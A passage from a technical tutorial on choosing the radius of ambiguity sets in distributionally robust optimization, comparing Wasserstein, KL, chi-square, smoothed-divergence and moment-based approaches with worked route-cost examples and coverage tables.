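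The sampling error is proportional to $L$ as well. A loss with this slope varies by at most $LD$ in total, so Hoeffding's inequality limits the amount by which the record understates its expected value. The margin is large enough if

$$rL \;\ge\; LD\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\eta)}{2N}}, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad r \;\ge\; D\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\eta)}{2N}}.$$

The Lipschitz constant cancels because the estimation error and the worst-case increase in loss at a given radius both grow in proportion to it. The radius also does not depend on the number of components, so it shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$ in any dimension.

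In the twenty-route example, this allows a much smaller radius. Suppose the planner records the costs of all twenty routes on each of 100 days. Each outcome is then a list of twenty numbers, and the loss from choosing a route is one of them. Dividing the 5% failure probability among the routes gives a radius of $\sqrt{\log(400)/200} = 0.173$, and every route's certificate is valid at once with probability 95%. Covering the joint distribution of all twenty costs would require a radius of at least 0.38 if the costs were independent and evenly spread.

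This argument has two gaps. When outcomes are bounded, the margin can be smaller than $rL$, because the bound may keep the adversary from making the outcome that much worse. Planners also often choose from a continuum of plans, and the failure probability can't be divided directly among them. Several groups have closed these gaps, each for its own class of losses.

### Covering the right plan instead of the right distribution

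Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, require the ball to contain some distribution for which the truly best plan is optimal, but not necessarily the true distribution itself. Their profile function gives, for each plan, the distance from the nominal distribution to the nearest distribution that makes the plan optimal. They set the radius to a high quantile, such as the 95th percentile, of this distance for the truly best plan.

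In a simple case, the plan is a single number $x$ that forecasts the next trip's cost $Z$, with loss $(x-Z)^2$. The best forecast is the true mean, so the ball only has to contain some distribution with that mean. Shifting the recorded mean by 0.01 requires a Wasserstein distance of 0.01. The radius therefore has to be at least as large as the error in the recorded mean, which is below 1.96 × 0.02 = 0.039 about 95% of the time. With a radius of 0.039, the forecasts that are optimal for some distribution in the ball run from 0.261 to 0.339, which is the usual 95% confidence interval for the mean.

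The method suits losses smooth enough that the best plan is the one where the expected slope of the loss is zero. As Gao describes the results, the radius can shrink as $1/\sqrt N$, and the planner gets a confidence region for the best plan.

However, the guarantee does not ensure that the certificate is at least the true cost, which a safety case would need. It also holds only in the limit of large samples with the dimension fixed, except in one high-dimensional regression problem. A planner with 100 records and 50 components has little reason to rely on that limit.

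### Gao's bound and its residual

Gao's own result applies at finite sample sizes and covers the certificate directly. With a radius of order $1/\sqrt N$, up to logarithmic factors, the following holds with high probability for all plans at once:

$$c(x) \;\le\; \hat C(x) + \varepsilon_N, \qquad \varepsilon_N \text{ of order } 1/N \text{ up to logarithmic factors.}$$

The guarantee is uniform, but the planner has to add a small residual $\varepsilon_N$ to the certificate before using it as a bound. Quadrupling the data halves the radius and cuts the residual to about a quarter, so the residual eventually becomes negligible relative to the margin. With 100 records, the residual may still matter, depending on the problem's constants.

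Gao first proves that, for a single loss, the probability that the average over the record falls below the expected loss by a given amount decreases exponentially with N. The rate depends on the radius the ball needs to add a margin of that amount. Losses that the adversary can easily inflate are thus the ones with large sampling errors, so the same radius works for all losses. Gao then extends the result to a family of losses, using measures of how rich the family is.

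For $W_1$, the relevant slope is the steepest slope of the loss anywhere. The 2-Wasserstein distance, which is the root-mean-square length of the moves, uses the root-mean-square slope over the record instead, and requires losses whose slope changes smoothly. Gao works through stock ordering, linear prediction, portfolio choice and neural networks.

Unlike coverage, this approach protects the planner only for losses in the chosen family. These slope arguments don't handle the chance of a missed connection, for example, because the loss jumps from 0 to 1 at a cost of 0.55 and so has no finite Lipschitz constant. Even with coverage, the certificate for such a loss can be very loose. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give an extreme case in which every outcome is exactly 0 and the loss is 1 for anything above 0. The true expected loss is 0, but the worst-case expected loss is 1 at every positive radius.

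### Exact bounds at the same rate

Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023), in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, remove the residual. They show that, with high probability, $c(x) \le \hat C(x)$ for every plan, with a 2-Wasserstein radius of order $1/\sqrt N$. Coverage in the 2-Wasserstein distance requires a large radius even for a single trip cost. Fournier's bound on that radius is $1.05/N^{1/4}$, or 0.33 for 100 trips.

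Their proof rewrites the adversary's problem. Instead of a fixed budget, the adversary pays a price $\lambda$ for transport:

$$\hat C = \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\Big\{\lambda r^2 + \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[\varphi_\lambda(Z)]\Big\}, \qquad \varphi_\lambda(z) = \max_{z'}\Big\{\ell(z') - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|z-z'\|^2\Big\}.$$

The main steps are:

- They show that the best price $\lambda$ stays above a positive minimum.
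- Given that minimum, replacing the record $\hat P$ by the truth $P_0$ changes the average of $\varphi_\lambda$ by at most $\lambda$ times a small quantity $s_N$, for all prices and losses together.
- That error has the same form as the first term, so it can be subtracted from $r^2$. The certificate is therefore at least the worst case over a ball around the true distribution, with the slightly smaller squared radius $r^2 - s_N$.
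- A ball around the truth contains the truth, so this worst case is at least the true expected loss.

Part of the radius thus covers sampling error, and the rest protects against a change in the distribution. For a radius $r$ and a minimum radius $r_N$ of order $1/\sqrt N$, the certificate remains valid for any new distribution whose squared distance from $P_0$ is at most $r(r - r_N)$. A radius of $2r_N$ therefore covers shifts of up to about $1.4r_N$.

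The losses must be twice differentiable with well-behaved derivatives, and the outcomes must lie in a bounded convex region. No loss may be flat across all the outcomes that occur, because the adversary could not then add any margin to it. The main theorem also restricts how losses behave near their maximum.

The theorem also sets an upper limit on the radius. This limit depends on the critical radius, the smallest radius at which, for some loss in the family, the adversary can move every outcome to the worst one. For the route's mean cost, the critical radius is about 0.51 in the paper's units, which halve the squared distance, and the theorem allows radii up to a little under half of that. With 100 trips and a 5% failure probability, the minimum radius is below this limit only if two constants, whose values the theorem does not give, add up to less than about 1.3.

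*Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (Le and Malick, 2024) extends the exact guarantee to almost any transport cost and to continuous losses that are not differentiable everywhere, including those of most neural networks. The paper's radius limits the transport cost itself, so if that cost is the squared distance, a radius of order $1/\sqrt N$ corresponds to a distance of order $N^{-1/4}$. The distance shrinks at the faster $1/\sqrt N$ rate only when the cost is proportional to distance.

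Le and Malick also state their constants, so the theorem can be tried on the route. For a single plan with a true mean of 0.30, a 5% failure probability and a transport cost equal to ordinary distance, the theorem applies only with more than about 12 million recorded trips, even at the most favourable value for the minimum price. The radius it then requires is about 0.17, whereas the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality gave 0.136 with 100 trips. Le and Malick list the constants among the limitations of their work and suggest that studying specific models would improve them.

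The exact results show how the radius should scale with the data, but they don't yet give a numerical radius for small samples. For a finite list of plans, Hoeffding's inequality with the failure probability divided among the plans gives one, provided the margin is $rL$.

### Sets that use known structure

A planner who still needs coverage can sometimes avoid the curse of dimensionality by using knowledge about the outcomes. In the simplest case, the twenty route costs are independent, so the planner only has to learn twenty one-dimensional distributions. The nominal distribution is the product of the twenty empirical distributions, and the ambiguity set contains all products whose components each lie in their own Wasserstein ball.

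Dividing the 5% among the routes and applying the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality to each gives a radius of $\sqrt{\log(800)/200} = 0.183$ per route. The resulting set contains the true joint distribution with probability at least 95%. Halving every radius takes roughly four times the data, whereas halving the radius of an ordinary Wasserstein ball in twenty dimensions would take about a million times the data.

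The guarantee fails if the routes are not independent. When snow slows all of them on the same day, the true joint distribution is not a product and lies outside the set. This doesn't affect a planner who picks one route, because the certificate for that route depends only on its own distribution. But it matters for a plan that keeps a second route as a backup, which fails exactly when both routes are slow at the same time.

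*Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Papagoudis and Boskos, October 2026) divides the outcome space into regions and gives each region its own budget for moving the probability that starts there. An ordinary Wasserstein ball has a single transport budget, and the adversary can use all of it in the region that matters most to the plan. But when many samples are spread evenly over the outcome space, the discrepancy between the empirical and true distributions should be spread fairly evenly too. The reformulated problem has one dual multiplier per region instead of a single multiplier, and for common types of loss it remains a convex program that standard software can solve.

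They tested this by placing two fire stations in a long, narrow city, each responsible for incidents in one rectangle. They drew 100 datasets of 100 incidents and sized both kinds of set for 70% coverage. The ordinary ball had a radius of 0.319. The three local budgets were 0.100, 0.195 and 0.109, which add up to 0.404, so the adversary had a larger total budget but couldn't concentrate it. The local sets led to a lower true expected cost in 93% of trials for one station and 68% for the other.

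Papagoudis and Boskos set the radii in this experiment by simulation, not from a concentration bound. They assumed that the true distribution belonged to a known family, simulated many datasets from members of that family, and chose budgets large enough to reach 70% coverage for each member they tried. The family contained the true distribution, so the comparison is a fair test of the shape of the set. A planner without such a family can't yet size the local budgets with a finite-sample guarantee, and Papagoudis and Boskos leave that analysis to future work.

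## Setting a KL or other divergence radius

A KL radius has no units, so planners usually set it using the chi-square test, which measures how much recorded frequencies tend to differ from true probabilities.

### The chi-square rule

Suppose there are only $k$ possible outcomes. Outcome $i$ has true probability $p_i$ and makes up a share $\hat p_i$ of the N records. The rule starts from the divergence

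$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat P \,\|\, P_0) = \sum_{i=1}^k \hat p_i \log\frac{\hat p_i}{p_i},$$

which has the record in first place and the truth in second, the reverse of the KL ball defined at the start. Write each share as $\hat p_i = p_i + e_i$. The errors $e_i$ sum to zero, and expanding the logarithm for small errors leaves half the sum of $e_i^2/p_i$. Multiplying by $2N$ gives

$$2N\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat P\,\|\,P_0) \;\approx\; \sum_{i=1}^k \frac{(N\hat p_i - Np_i)^2}{Np_i}.$$

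The right-hand side is Pearson's chi-square statistic, which compares the observed count of each outcome with the expected count. With enough data it behaves like the sum of $k-1$ squared independent standard normal variables, a chi-square distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. (One degree is lost because the shares have to add up to 1.) For 95% coverage, the radius is therefore

$$r = \frac{\chi^2_{k-1,\,0.95}}{2N}.$$

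The resulting ball contains every distribution that this test would not reject at the 5% level. This idea is related to the detection-error radii that some planners set by judgment.

Jin, Laeven and den Hertog (2025), in *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities*, give the same rule for any smooth divergence of the form $\sum_i \hat p_i\,\phi(p_i/\hat p_i)$. They multiply the radius by the second derivative of $\phi$ at 1, which is 1 for KL and 2 for the chi-square distance. They note that swapping the two arguments doesn't change the limiting distribution, so the rule gives the same radius for either order.

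The planner can apply the rule to the route by sorting the 100 recorded costs into 20 bins, each 0.05 wide. The 95% quantile with 19 degrees of freedom is 30.1, so the radius is 30.1/200 = 0.151. With one degree of freedom, the quantile is 3.84 and the radius is 0.019. For these two radii, the first-order formula $0.30 + 0.20\sqrt{2r}$ gives worst-case means of about 0.41 and 0.34.

The formula is only a rough approximation at the larger radius. If the adversary can only reweight recorded costs, two records with the route's mean and standard deviation can have different exact worst-case means. When half the trips cost 0.10 and half cost 0.50, the worst-case mean is 0.402 at the larger radius and 0.339 at the smaller one. When 80 trips cost 0.20 and 20 cost 0.70, it is 0.431 and 0.343. The direction of the divergence also starts to matter at the larger radius, where swapping the arguments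 lowers the second record's worst-case mean from 0.431 to 0.422.

Binning causes a bigger problem. With the same data, 5 bins give a radius of 0.047 and a worst-case mean of about 0.36, while 50 bins give 0.33 and about 0.46. Fewer bins give a smaller radius, but the ball only covers the bin probabilities, not where the costs fall within each bin. With 5 bins, the location of costs within bins could by itself change the mean by up to 0.20. With 20 bins, each bin holds only five trips on average, which makes the large-sample approximation less reliable.

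### One degree of freedom instead of k − 1

Lam tested both radii on a shop that orders 30 units of a product before knowing the demand. Each unit costs 3 and sells for 10, leftover units sell for 5, and each unit of unmet demand costs another 4. Demand follows an exponential distribution with mean 20, rounded to $k$ evenly spaced values up to 50.

In each run, Lam drew 30 demands, built the ball around them, and checked whether the true expected cost lay between the lowest and highest expected costs over the ball. Lam did 1,000 runs for each of four values of $k$ between 5 and 20, aiming for 95% coverage. With $k-1$ degrees of freedom, the interval contained the true cost in 99.6% of runs for $k=5$ and in 100% for the larger values. With one degree of freedom, coverage was about 94% to 95%, as accurate as the textbook interval based on the standard error.

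The $k-1$ rule is too cautious for the route with 20 bins because it allows for errors that don't affect the cost. There, $2N$ times the divergence between the recorded and true distributions is a sum of 19 squared errors, and only the one in the direction that changes the mean cost affects the certificate. The rule sets a radius large enough for all 19 errors together, and the adversary can use the whole radius on that one. The resulting worst-case mean of 0.41 is 5.5 standard errors above the recorded mean, while a two-sided 95% interval needs only 1.96.

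### Why a ball that misses the truth can still work

A ball sized with one degree of freedom usually excludes the true distribution, and always does when demand is continuous. In Lam's runs with continuous demand, the interval still contained the true cost 93% of the time with 30 records and 94.5% of the time with 50.

The explanation comes from empirical likelihood, a method that Owen introduced in 1988. Give the recorded outcomes $z_1,\dots,z_N$ new weights $w_1,\dots,w_N$. The likelihood of the record under these weights is their product, which is largest when every weight is $1/N$. For any candidate mean $\mu$, define

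$$R(\mu) = \max_w\Big\{\prod_{i=1}^N N w_i \;:\; \sum_i w_i z_i = \mu,\; \sum_i w_i = 1,\; w_i \ge 0\Big\}.$$

This is how well the best reweighting with mean $\mu$ explains the record, relative to equal weights. The link to the ball takes three steps:

- The divergence of the record from a reweighting is $-\frac1N\sum_i\log(Nw_i)$, so $-2\log R(\mu)$ is $2N$ times the smallest divergence at which the mean can be $\mu$.
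- The true mean $\mu_0$ therefore lies between the best-case and worst-case means over a ball of radius $q/(2N)$ exactly when $-2\log R(\mu_0) \le q$.
- Owen's theorem says that $-2\log R(\mu_0)$ approaches a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, whatever the true distribution, as long as its variance is finite and not zero.

So the ball only has to contain some reweighting of the record that gives the true expected cost. There is one degree of freedom because the expected cost is a single number.

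The radius of 0.019 gives a two-sided interval. A one-sided 95% bound requires only the 90% quantile, which gives the earlier radius of 0.0135.

### From one plan to every plan

Owen's theorem applies to a plan fixed in advance. Lam extends it to all plans at once by treating $-2\log R$ as a function of the plan $x$. In the limit, this function becomes a chi-square process $G(x)^2$, where each $G(x)$ is a standard normal variable and the correlation between $G(x)$ and $G(x')$ equals the correlation between the costs of plans $x$ and $x'$. Every plan's interval is valid when the maximum of $G(x)^2$ over all plans is at most $q$, so the planner sets $q$ to the 95% quantile of that maximum and the radius to $q/(2N)$. The planner can estimate the correlations from the record.

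For a plan described by a single number, Lam approximates $q$ by solving

$$\Pr(\chi^2_1 \ge q) + \frac{T}{\pi}\,e^{-q/2} = 0.05.$$

Here $T$ measures how much the pattern of costs changes across the whole range of plans. It is zero if all plans' costs are perfectly correlated. If the planner can split traffic in any proportion between two uncorrelated routes, $T$ is $\pi/2$.

With 100 records, the radii come out as follows. The last column gives the first-order worst-case mean of the original route.

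| What has to hold with 95% probability | Quantile | Radius | Worst-case mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The interval for one route fixed in advance | 3.84 | 0.019 | 0.339 |
| The intervals for two uncorrelated routes | 5.00 | 0.025 | 0.345 |
| The intervals for every split between the two | 5.54 | 0.028 | 0.347 |
| The intervals for twenty uncorrelated routes | 9.10 | 0.045 | 0.360 |
| Coverage of the whole distribution over 20 bins | 30.1 | 0.151 | 0.410 |

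Allowing every split between two routes requires only a slightly larger radius than allowing just the two routes, because neighbouring splits have nearly the same errors. If the available plans were so varied that their costs could depend on the bins in any way, the process quantile would rise to 30.1, the same as for coverage.

Lam repeated the stock-ordering test with twenty order sizes at once, five possible demands and between 20 and 80 records:

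| Radius | True cost inside the interval, one fixed order | Inside for all twenty orders |
|---|---|---|
| $k-1$ degrees of freedom | 99.6–100% | 98.3–98.9% |
| One degree of freedom | 94.1–95.4% | 85.6–86.8% |
| Chi-square process | – | 94.4–95.0% |

With continuous demand, the one-degree radius protected all twenty orders only 82% to 85% of the time, and the process radius 93% to 96%.

The radius can also change the decision. If the adversary may only reweight recorded trips, the planner switches to the steadier second route from earlier at a radius of about 0.056. The planner therefore switches at the coverage radius of 0.151 and pays an expected 0.05 more per trip, but stays on the first route at a radius of 0.025, which is enough for two uncorrelated routes.

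The result holds only for large samples, and Lam requires that every plan's cost vary and that the family of plans not be too rich. The second condition is met if the cost changes gradually as the plan changes, with a rate of change that has finite variance.

### Intervals for the best achievable cost

A planner may want to know the cost of the best possible plan, which is a weaker target than the cost of the chosen one. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, show that one degree of freedom is enough for this however many plans there are, provided one plan is strictly best. This is because, in a large sample, only plans very similar to the best one can compete with it, and their errors are almost the same. The confidence interval for the best plan's cost runs from the lowest cost of any plan under any distribution in the ball to the lowest certificate. Its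 coverage approaches 95% as the sample grows.

This does not hold when routes tie for best. If twenty independent routes are equally good, the upper end at the one-sided 95% radius is valid only about 36% of the time, as in the earlier example.

Dependence between records also affects coverage. Duchi and colleagues give the limiting coverage for records from a Markov chain, where each outcome depends on the one before. If the correlation between successive trips is 0.5 and halves with each further trip, the average cost has three times the variance it would have with independent trips. A nominal 95% interval then contains the true mean cost about 74% of the time. Their correction splits the records into consecutive blocks and uses the variation between blocks to widen the interval.

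Even with independent data, the large-sample guarantee can require many samples before it is accurate. Duchi and colleagues simulated several problems 1,250 times at each sample size, using a chi-square divergence ball with a 95% target. Two of the problems minimize conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst cases.

| Problem | 20 records | 100 records | 1,000 records | 10,000 records |
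|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio of 20 assets | 75% | 91% | 95% | 96% |
| Ordering several products | 30% | 78% | 93% | 95% |
| Conditional value at risk, normal data | 92% | 94% | 95% | 94% |
| Conditional value at risk, heavy-tailed data | 29% | 46% | 53% | 67% |

With the one-degree radius, coverage on the heavy-tailed problem reached 94% only at 100,000 records. Ordinary intervals based on the normal distribution did much better, with coverage close to 94% or above at every sample size. A planner with 100 records, including a few very large losses, should simulate a similar problem before trusting the one-degree radius.

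### The least cautious certificate with an exponential guarantee

The chi-square radii keep the failure probability fixed as data accumulate. In *From Data to Decisions*, Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017) instead require it to fall at least as fast as $e^{-rN}$, whatever the true distribution. They look for the lowest certificate that meets this requirement among all those that depend continuously on the recorded frequencies.

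For a finite list of outcomes, the answer is the worst-case expected cost over the ball

$$\{P : \mathrm{KL}(\hat P \,\|\, P) \le r\}.$$

The record again comes first and the candidate distribution second. Nothing in the problem requires the certificate to come from an ambiguity set, so the ball is a result and not an assumption. The proof rests on Sanov's theorem, which says that if $P$ is the truth, the probability of a record with frequencies close to $P'$ is about $e^{-N\,\mathrm{KL}(P'\|P)}$. The argument then runs:

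- The ball's certificate can fail only if the truth lies outside the ball, so that $\mathrm{KL}(\hat P\|P_0) > r$. By Sanov's theorem, the probability of this falls at rate $r$ or faster.
- Suppose another method gives a lower certificate for some record $P'$. Then there is a distribution $P$ with $\mathrm{KL}(P'\|P) < r$ whose expected cost is above that certificate.
- If $P$ is the truth, records close to $P'$ turn up with a probability that falls more slowly than $e^{-rN}$, and the certificate is too low for all of them. The other method therefore breaks the requirement.

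The theorem also holds for the plan chosen after seeing the data. In *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023) strengthen it to cover all plans at once. They also show that any closed, convex ambiguity set that achieves rate $r$ for every loss must contain this KL ball.

For a sample of $N$ records, Van Parys and colleagues bound the failure probability by $(N+1)^d e^{-rN}$, where $r$ is the radius and $d$ is the number of possible outcomes. For the route with 20 bins and 100 trips, a 5% bound requires a radius of 0.95, more than six times the chi-square coverage radius. As $N$ increases, $(N+1)^d$ grows much more slowly than the exponential falls, but with 100 records it still accounts for most of the required radius.

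With a fixed radius, the target failure probability falls as the record grows. At $r = 0.03$, it is about 5% with 100 trips, but about one in ten trillion with 1,000. The margin of roughly $\sqrt{2r}$ standard deviations never shrinks, so in the limit the planner minimizes the true cost plus this margin and may never converge to the best plan.

For example, suppose one route costs either 0.10 or 0.50 and another costs either 0.30 or 0.40, with both outcomes equally likely on each route. The first costs 0.05 less on average. But at any fixed radius above about 0.059, the planner ends up choosing the second, no matter how many trips are in the record. The planner converges to the best plan only if the radius shrinks towards zero, and then the exponential guarantee no longer holds.

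### Outcomes that never appear in the record

The main weakness of divergence balls is that they either exclude outcomes missing from the record or cap their total probability. A ball based on $\mathrm{KL}(P\|\hat P)$ only reweights recorded outcomes, so it gives unseen ones no probability. With $\mathrm{KL}(\hat P\|P)$, the adversary can give unseen outcomes a total probability of up to $1-e^{-r}$, which is 1.9% at a radius of 0.019 and 14% at 0.151. Lam's ball uses this second direction but allows weight only on recorded values, so it also excludes unseen outcomes.

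Suppose a route costs 0.30 on 99% of trips and 1 on the other 1%, when a bridge is closed, so its true mean cost is 0.307. About 37% of 100-trip records contain no closure. For those records, any ball that only reweights the data gives a certificate of 0.30 at every radius, which is below the true mean. If the planner knows that a cost of 1 is possible and uses $\mathrm{KL}(\hat P\|P)$ over both outcomes, a radius of 0.019 gives a valid certificate of 0.313 for the same records.

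Liu and colleagues prove that this failure is general. If a certificate can never exceed the worst loss in the record, no exponential rate holds for all true distributions. A bad outcome with probability $p$ is missing from the record with probability $(1-p)^N$, which falls arbitrarily slowly with $N$ when $p$ is small enough. They also find that a ball based on $\mathrm{KL}(P\|\hat P)$ or on the chi-square distance can guarantee an exponential rate only if it contains every distribution.

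This is consistent with Lam's theorem, which fixes the true distribution and lets the sample grow until rare outcomes have appeared often enough. But a planner with 100 observations can't tell whether they have. A ball that only reweights the data is a poor choice for safety work, where the worst outcomes are often ones nobody has yet observed.

Making the record the first argument of the divergence solves the problem only when the possible outcomes form a known, finite list. Liu and colleagues give a counterexample with outcomes spread evenly between −1 and 1, plans numbered from 0 to 1, and a loss that varies continuously with both. At least one plan's certificate is too low whatever the data. For any radius below $\log 2$, about 0.69, there is a loss for which even the chosen plan's certificate is always too low.

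The construction uses losses that oscillate like a sine wave, so that for any finite record some plan has a loss close to −1 at every recorded outcome, though its true average loss is about 0. The adversary can move a share $1-e^{-r}$ of the probability to the worst outcome, where the loss is 1, so the certificate is about $1 - 2e^{-r}$, which is below 0 whenever $r < \log 2$. Lam's condition on the richness of the plans rules out this family of losses, but a planner with a very flexible set of plans may not be able to check the condition.

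### Smoothing the divergence

Liu and colleagues repair the ball by letting the record move slightly before they measure its divergence from a candidate distribution:

$$D^\epsilon(\hat P, P) = \min_Q\big\{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) : W_1(\hat P, Q) \le \epsilon\big\}.$$

The ambiguity set contains every $P$ with $D^\epsilon(\hat P,P) \le r$, meaning that $P$ is within KL radius $r$ of some distribution $Q$ that lies within Wasserstein distance $\epsilon$ of the record. Because $Q$ can spread out the recorded points, the set can now contain continuous distributions.

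For any $\epsilon$ above zero, the probability that at least one plan's certificate fails falls at rate $r$ or faster. This holds under almost no conditions on the losses, however rich the family of plans is. As $\epsilon$ shrinks to zero, the certificate falls to that of the plain KL ball, and no method with the same guarantee can go lower.

Their explicit finite-sample bound is for a version that replaces $W_1$ with the Lévy-Prokhorov distance. Under this distance, two distributions are within $\epsilon$ of each other if one can be turned into the other by moving all but a share $\epsilon$ of the probability by at most $\epsilon$. The probability that any plan's certificate is too low is at most

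$$\left(\frac{8}{\epsilon}\right)^{C} e^{-rN},$$

where $C$ is the number of balls of radius $\epsilon/2$ needed to cover all possible outcomes.

This bound gives a large radius when the record is small. For the route with $\epsilon = 0.1$, ten intervals cover the costs from 0 to 1, and 95% confidence with 100 trips requires a KL radius of 0.47. The adversary could move 37% of the probability to a cost of 1, which raises the worst-case mean to at least 0.56. The Wasserstein ball of radius 0.136 gave a worst-case mean of 0.436 at the same confidence.

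With 10,000 trips, the KL radius drops to 0.005, but a fixed $\epsilon$ leaves a margin that more data can't remove. Reducing $\epsilon$ to 0.02 shrinks that margin but makes the required KL radius more than six times larger. Liu and colleagues also expect the certificate to become very sensitive to $\epsilon$ when the family of plans is complex.

The number of covering balls grows exponentially with dimension. Covering a nine-dimensional cube at $\epsilon = 0.1$ takes at least a billion balls, so even a KL radius of 1 would require more than four billion records. This approach needs no condition on the losses, but the number of records required grows with the size of the outcome space, much as it does for Wasserstein coverage.

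The smoothed version is also harder to compute than a plain KL ball, which requires only the loss at each recorded outcome and the largest possible loss. It requires the worst loss within a given distance of each recorded outcome, for a range of distances. Liu and colleagues show that a modest grid of distances is accurate enough, so the problem is about as hard as one with a Wasserstein ball if the planner can find these worst losses efficiently.

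## Setting bounds on means and covariances

The amount of data needed for a Wasserstein ball or a smoothed KL ball to contain the true distribution grows exponentially with the number of components. A moment-based set needs much less data because it only has to contain the true mean and covariance, but it still includes many wrong distributions no matter how much data the planner collects.

### Delage and Ye's formulas

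*Distributionally Robust Optimization Under Moment Uncertainty with Application to Data-Driven Problems* (Delage and Ye, 2010) gives formulas for the two slacks of the moment-based set defined earlier. For a single cost, $\gamma_1 = 0.25$ lets the mean lie up to half a standard deviation from its estimate, and $\gamma_2 = 1.44$ lets the spread around the estimated mean be up to 20% larger than the recorded standard deviation. The set also excludes any distribution that gives probability to impossible outcomes.

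Their theorem assumes independent records and bounded outcomes. Specifically, there must be a number $R$ such that $(Z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(Z-\mu) \le R^2$ always holds, where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the true mean and covariance. For a single cost, $R$ is the distance from the true mean to the most extreme possible outcome, in standard deviations. Li and Xing (2022), in *Globalized distributionally robust optimization based on samples*, restate the formulas. With $d$ components, N records and failure probability $\eta$, let

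$$\alpha = \frac{R^2}{\sqrt N}\left(\sqrt{1-\frac{d}{R^4}}+\sqrt{\log\frac4\eta}\right), \qquad \beta = \frac{R^2}{N}\left(2+\sqrt{2\log\frac2\eta}\right)^2.$$

The slacks are then

$$\gamma_1 = \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha-\beta}, \qquad \gamma_2 = \frac{1+\beta}{1-\alpha-\beta}.$$

The derivation goes as follows:

- With probability at least $1-\eta$, the estimated mean is within a squared distance $\beta$ of the true mean, measured in units of the true covariance, and $\Sigma \preceq \hat\Sigma/(1-\alpha-\beta)$.
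- Measuring that distance with the estimated covariance instead increases it by a factor of at most $1/(1-\alpha-\beta)$, which gives $\gamma_1$.
- Measuring the spread around $\hat\mu$ instead of $\mu$ adds at most $\beta\Sigma$. The total is at most $(1+\beta)\Sigma$, and replacing $\Sigma$ by its bound gives $\gamma_2$.

The true distribution therefore lies in the set with probability at least $1-\eta$, which is coverage.

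The theorem requires $N > R^4\big(\sqrt{1-d/R^4}+\sqrt{\log(2/\eta)}\big)^2$. The slacks also exist only if $\alpha + \beta < 1$, which is a stricter condition in the examples here. If the route's true mean and standard deviation are 0.30 and 0.20, the most extreme cost is 1, so $R = 0.70/0.20 = 3.5$. At 95% confidence, the theorem then requires about 1,280 trips, while $\alpha + \beta < 1$ requires about 1,940.

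Twenty uncorrelated routes with the same mean and standard deviation have $R^2 = 20 \times 3.5^2 = 245$, because all twenty could cost 1 on the same day. The planner then needs about 585,000 days of records. The last column below gives the worst-case mean of any one of these routes.

| Records | One route: $\gamma_1$, $\gamma_2$ | Worst-case mean | Twenty routes: $\gamma_1$, $\gamma_2$ | Worst-case mean |
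|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | no set | – | no set | – |
| 2,000 | 7.8, 65 | 0.860 | no set | – |
| 10,000 | 0.046, 1.73 | 0.343 | no set | – |
| 100,000 | 0.0031, 1.14 | 0.311 | no set | – |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00028, 1.04 | 0.303 | 0.023, 4.25 | 0.330 |

Going from one route to twenty multiplies the minimum sample size by about 300. This growth is much slower than exponential, but the formula is still very conservative. With 10,000 trips on one route, the standard error of the mean is 0.002, so the formula's margin of 0.043 is about 21 standard errors.

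Most of this caution comes from $R$. The required sample size grows roughly as $R^4$, and $R$ depends on the most extreme possible outcome, however unlikely. Because $R^2$ bounds a squared distance whose average is $d$, it can't be smaller than $d$. For twenty routes, the formula therefore requires at least 4,600 records, whatever the distribution.

### Replacing the formulas with bootstrap quantiles

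Planners usually estimate the slacks by resampling instead. The bootstrap treats the record as if it were the true distribution and measures how far off a fresh sample from it would be:

- Draw N records from the original N, with replacement, and compute the mean $\mu^*$ and covariance $\Sigma^*$ of this resample.
- Find the smallest $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ for which a set centred on $\mu^*$ and $\Sigma^*$ would contain the original record's distribution.
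- Repeat this thousands of times and take a high quantile of each slack. For 95% confidence, the planner can use the 97.5% quantile of each, which splits the failure probability equally.

*Data-Driven Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus, 2014) compares the two approaches at 90% confidence, using data from a two-dimensional standard normal distribution cut off at a distance of 9.2 from the centre.

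| Records | $\gamma_1$, formula | $\gamma_1$, bootstrap | $\gamma_2$, formula | $\gamma_2$, bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | no set | 0.061 | no set | 1.452 |
| 500 | no set | 0.012 | no set | 1.154 |
| 50,000 | no set | 0.0001 | no set | 1.015 |
| 100,000 | 0.083 | 0.00006 | 5.044 | 1.010 |

A normal distribution has less than $10^{-18}$ of its probability beyond that cut-off, so the cut-off makes no practical difference to the data. But it sets $R$ to 9.2, and at that value the formula requires about 64,000 records.

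The bootstrap values of $\gamma_1$ are close to $5.99/N$, where 5.99 is the 95% quantile of a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom. Planners calibrate KL balls in the same way. For the route with 100 trips, the equivalent value is about 5.02/100 = 0.05, which gives a worst-case mean of 0.345.

Bootstrap slacks are only approximately valid, so the planner gives up the finite-sample guarantee. The approximation can fail badly when the record contains no examples of a rare outcome. On the earlier route, for example, a bridge is closed on 1% of trips. If the record contains no closures, every resample is identical, so the bootstrap estimate of sampling error is zero and the certificate stays at 0.30, below the true mean.

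Delage and Ye's formula would not give a set for such a short record. A closure lies 9.95 standard deviations from this route's mean, so the formula requires about 98,000 trips, which would include about 980 closures. This requirement protects the planner only if they know $R$, which depends on the true mean and covariance. A planner who has never seen a closure may greatly underestimate $R$.

Another option is to assume that the data are normal. Li and Xing give slacks for this case, with

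$$\gamma_1 = \frac{d}{N-d}\,F_{0.95}(d, N-d),$$

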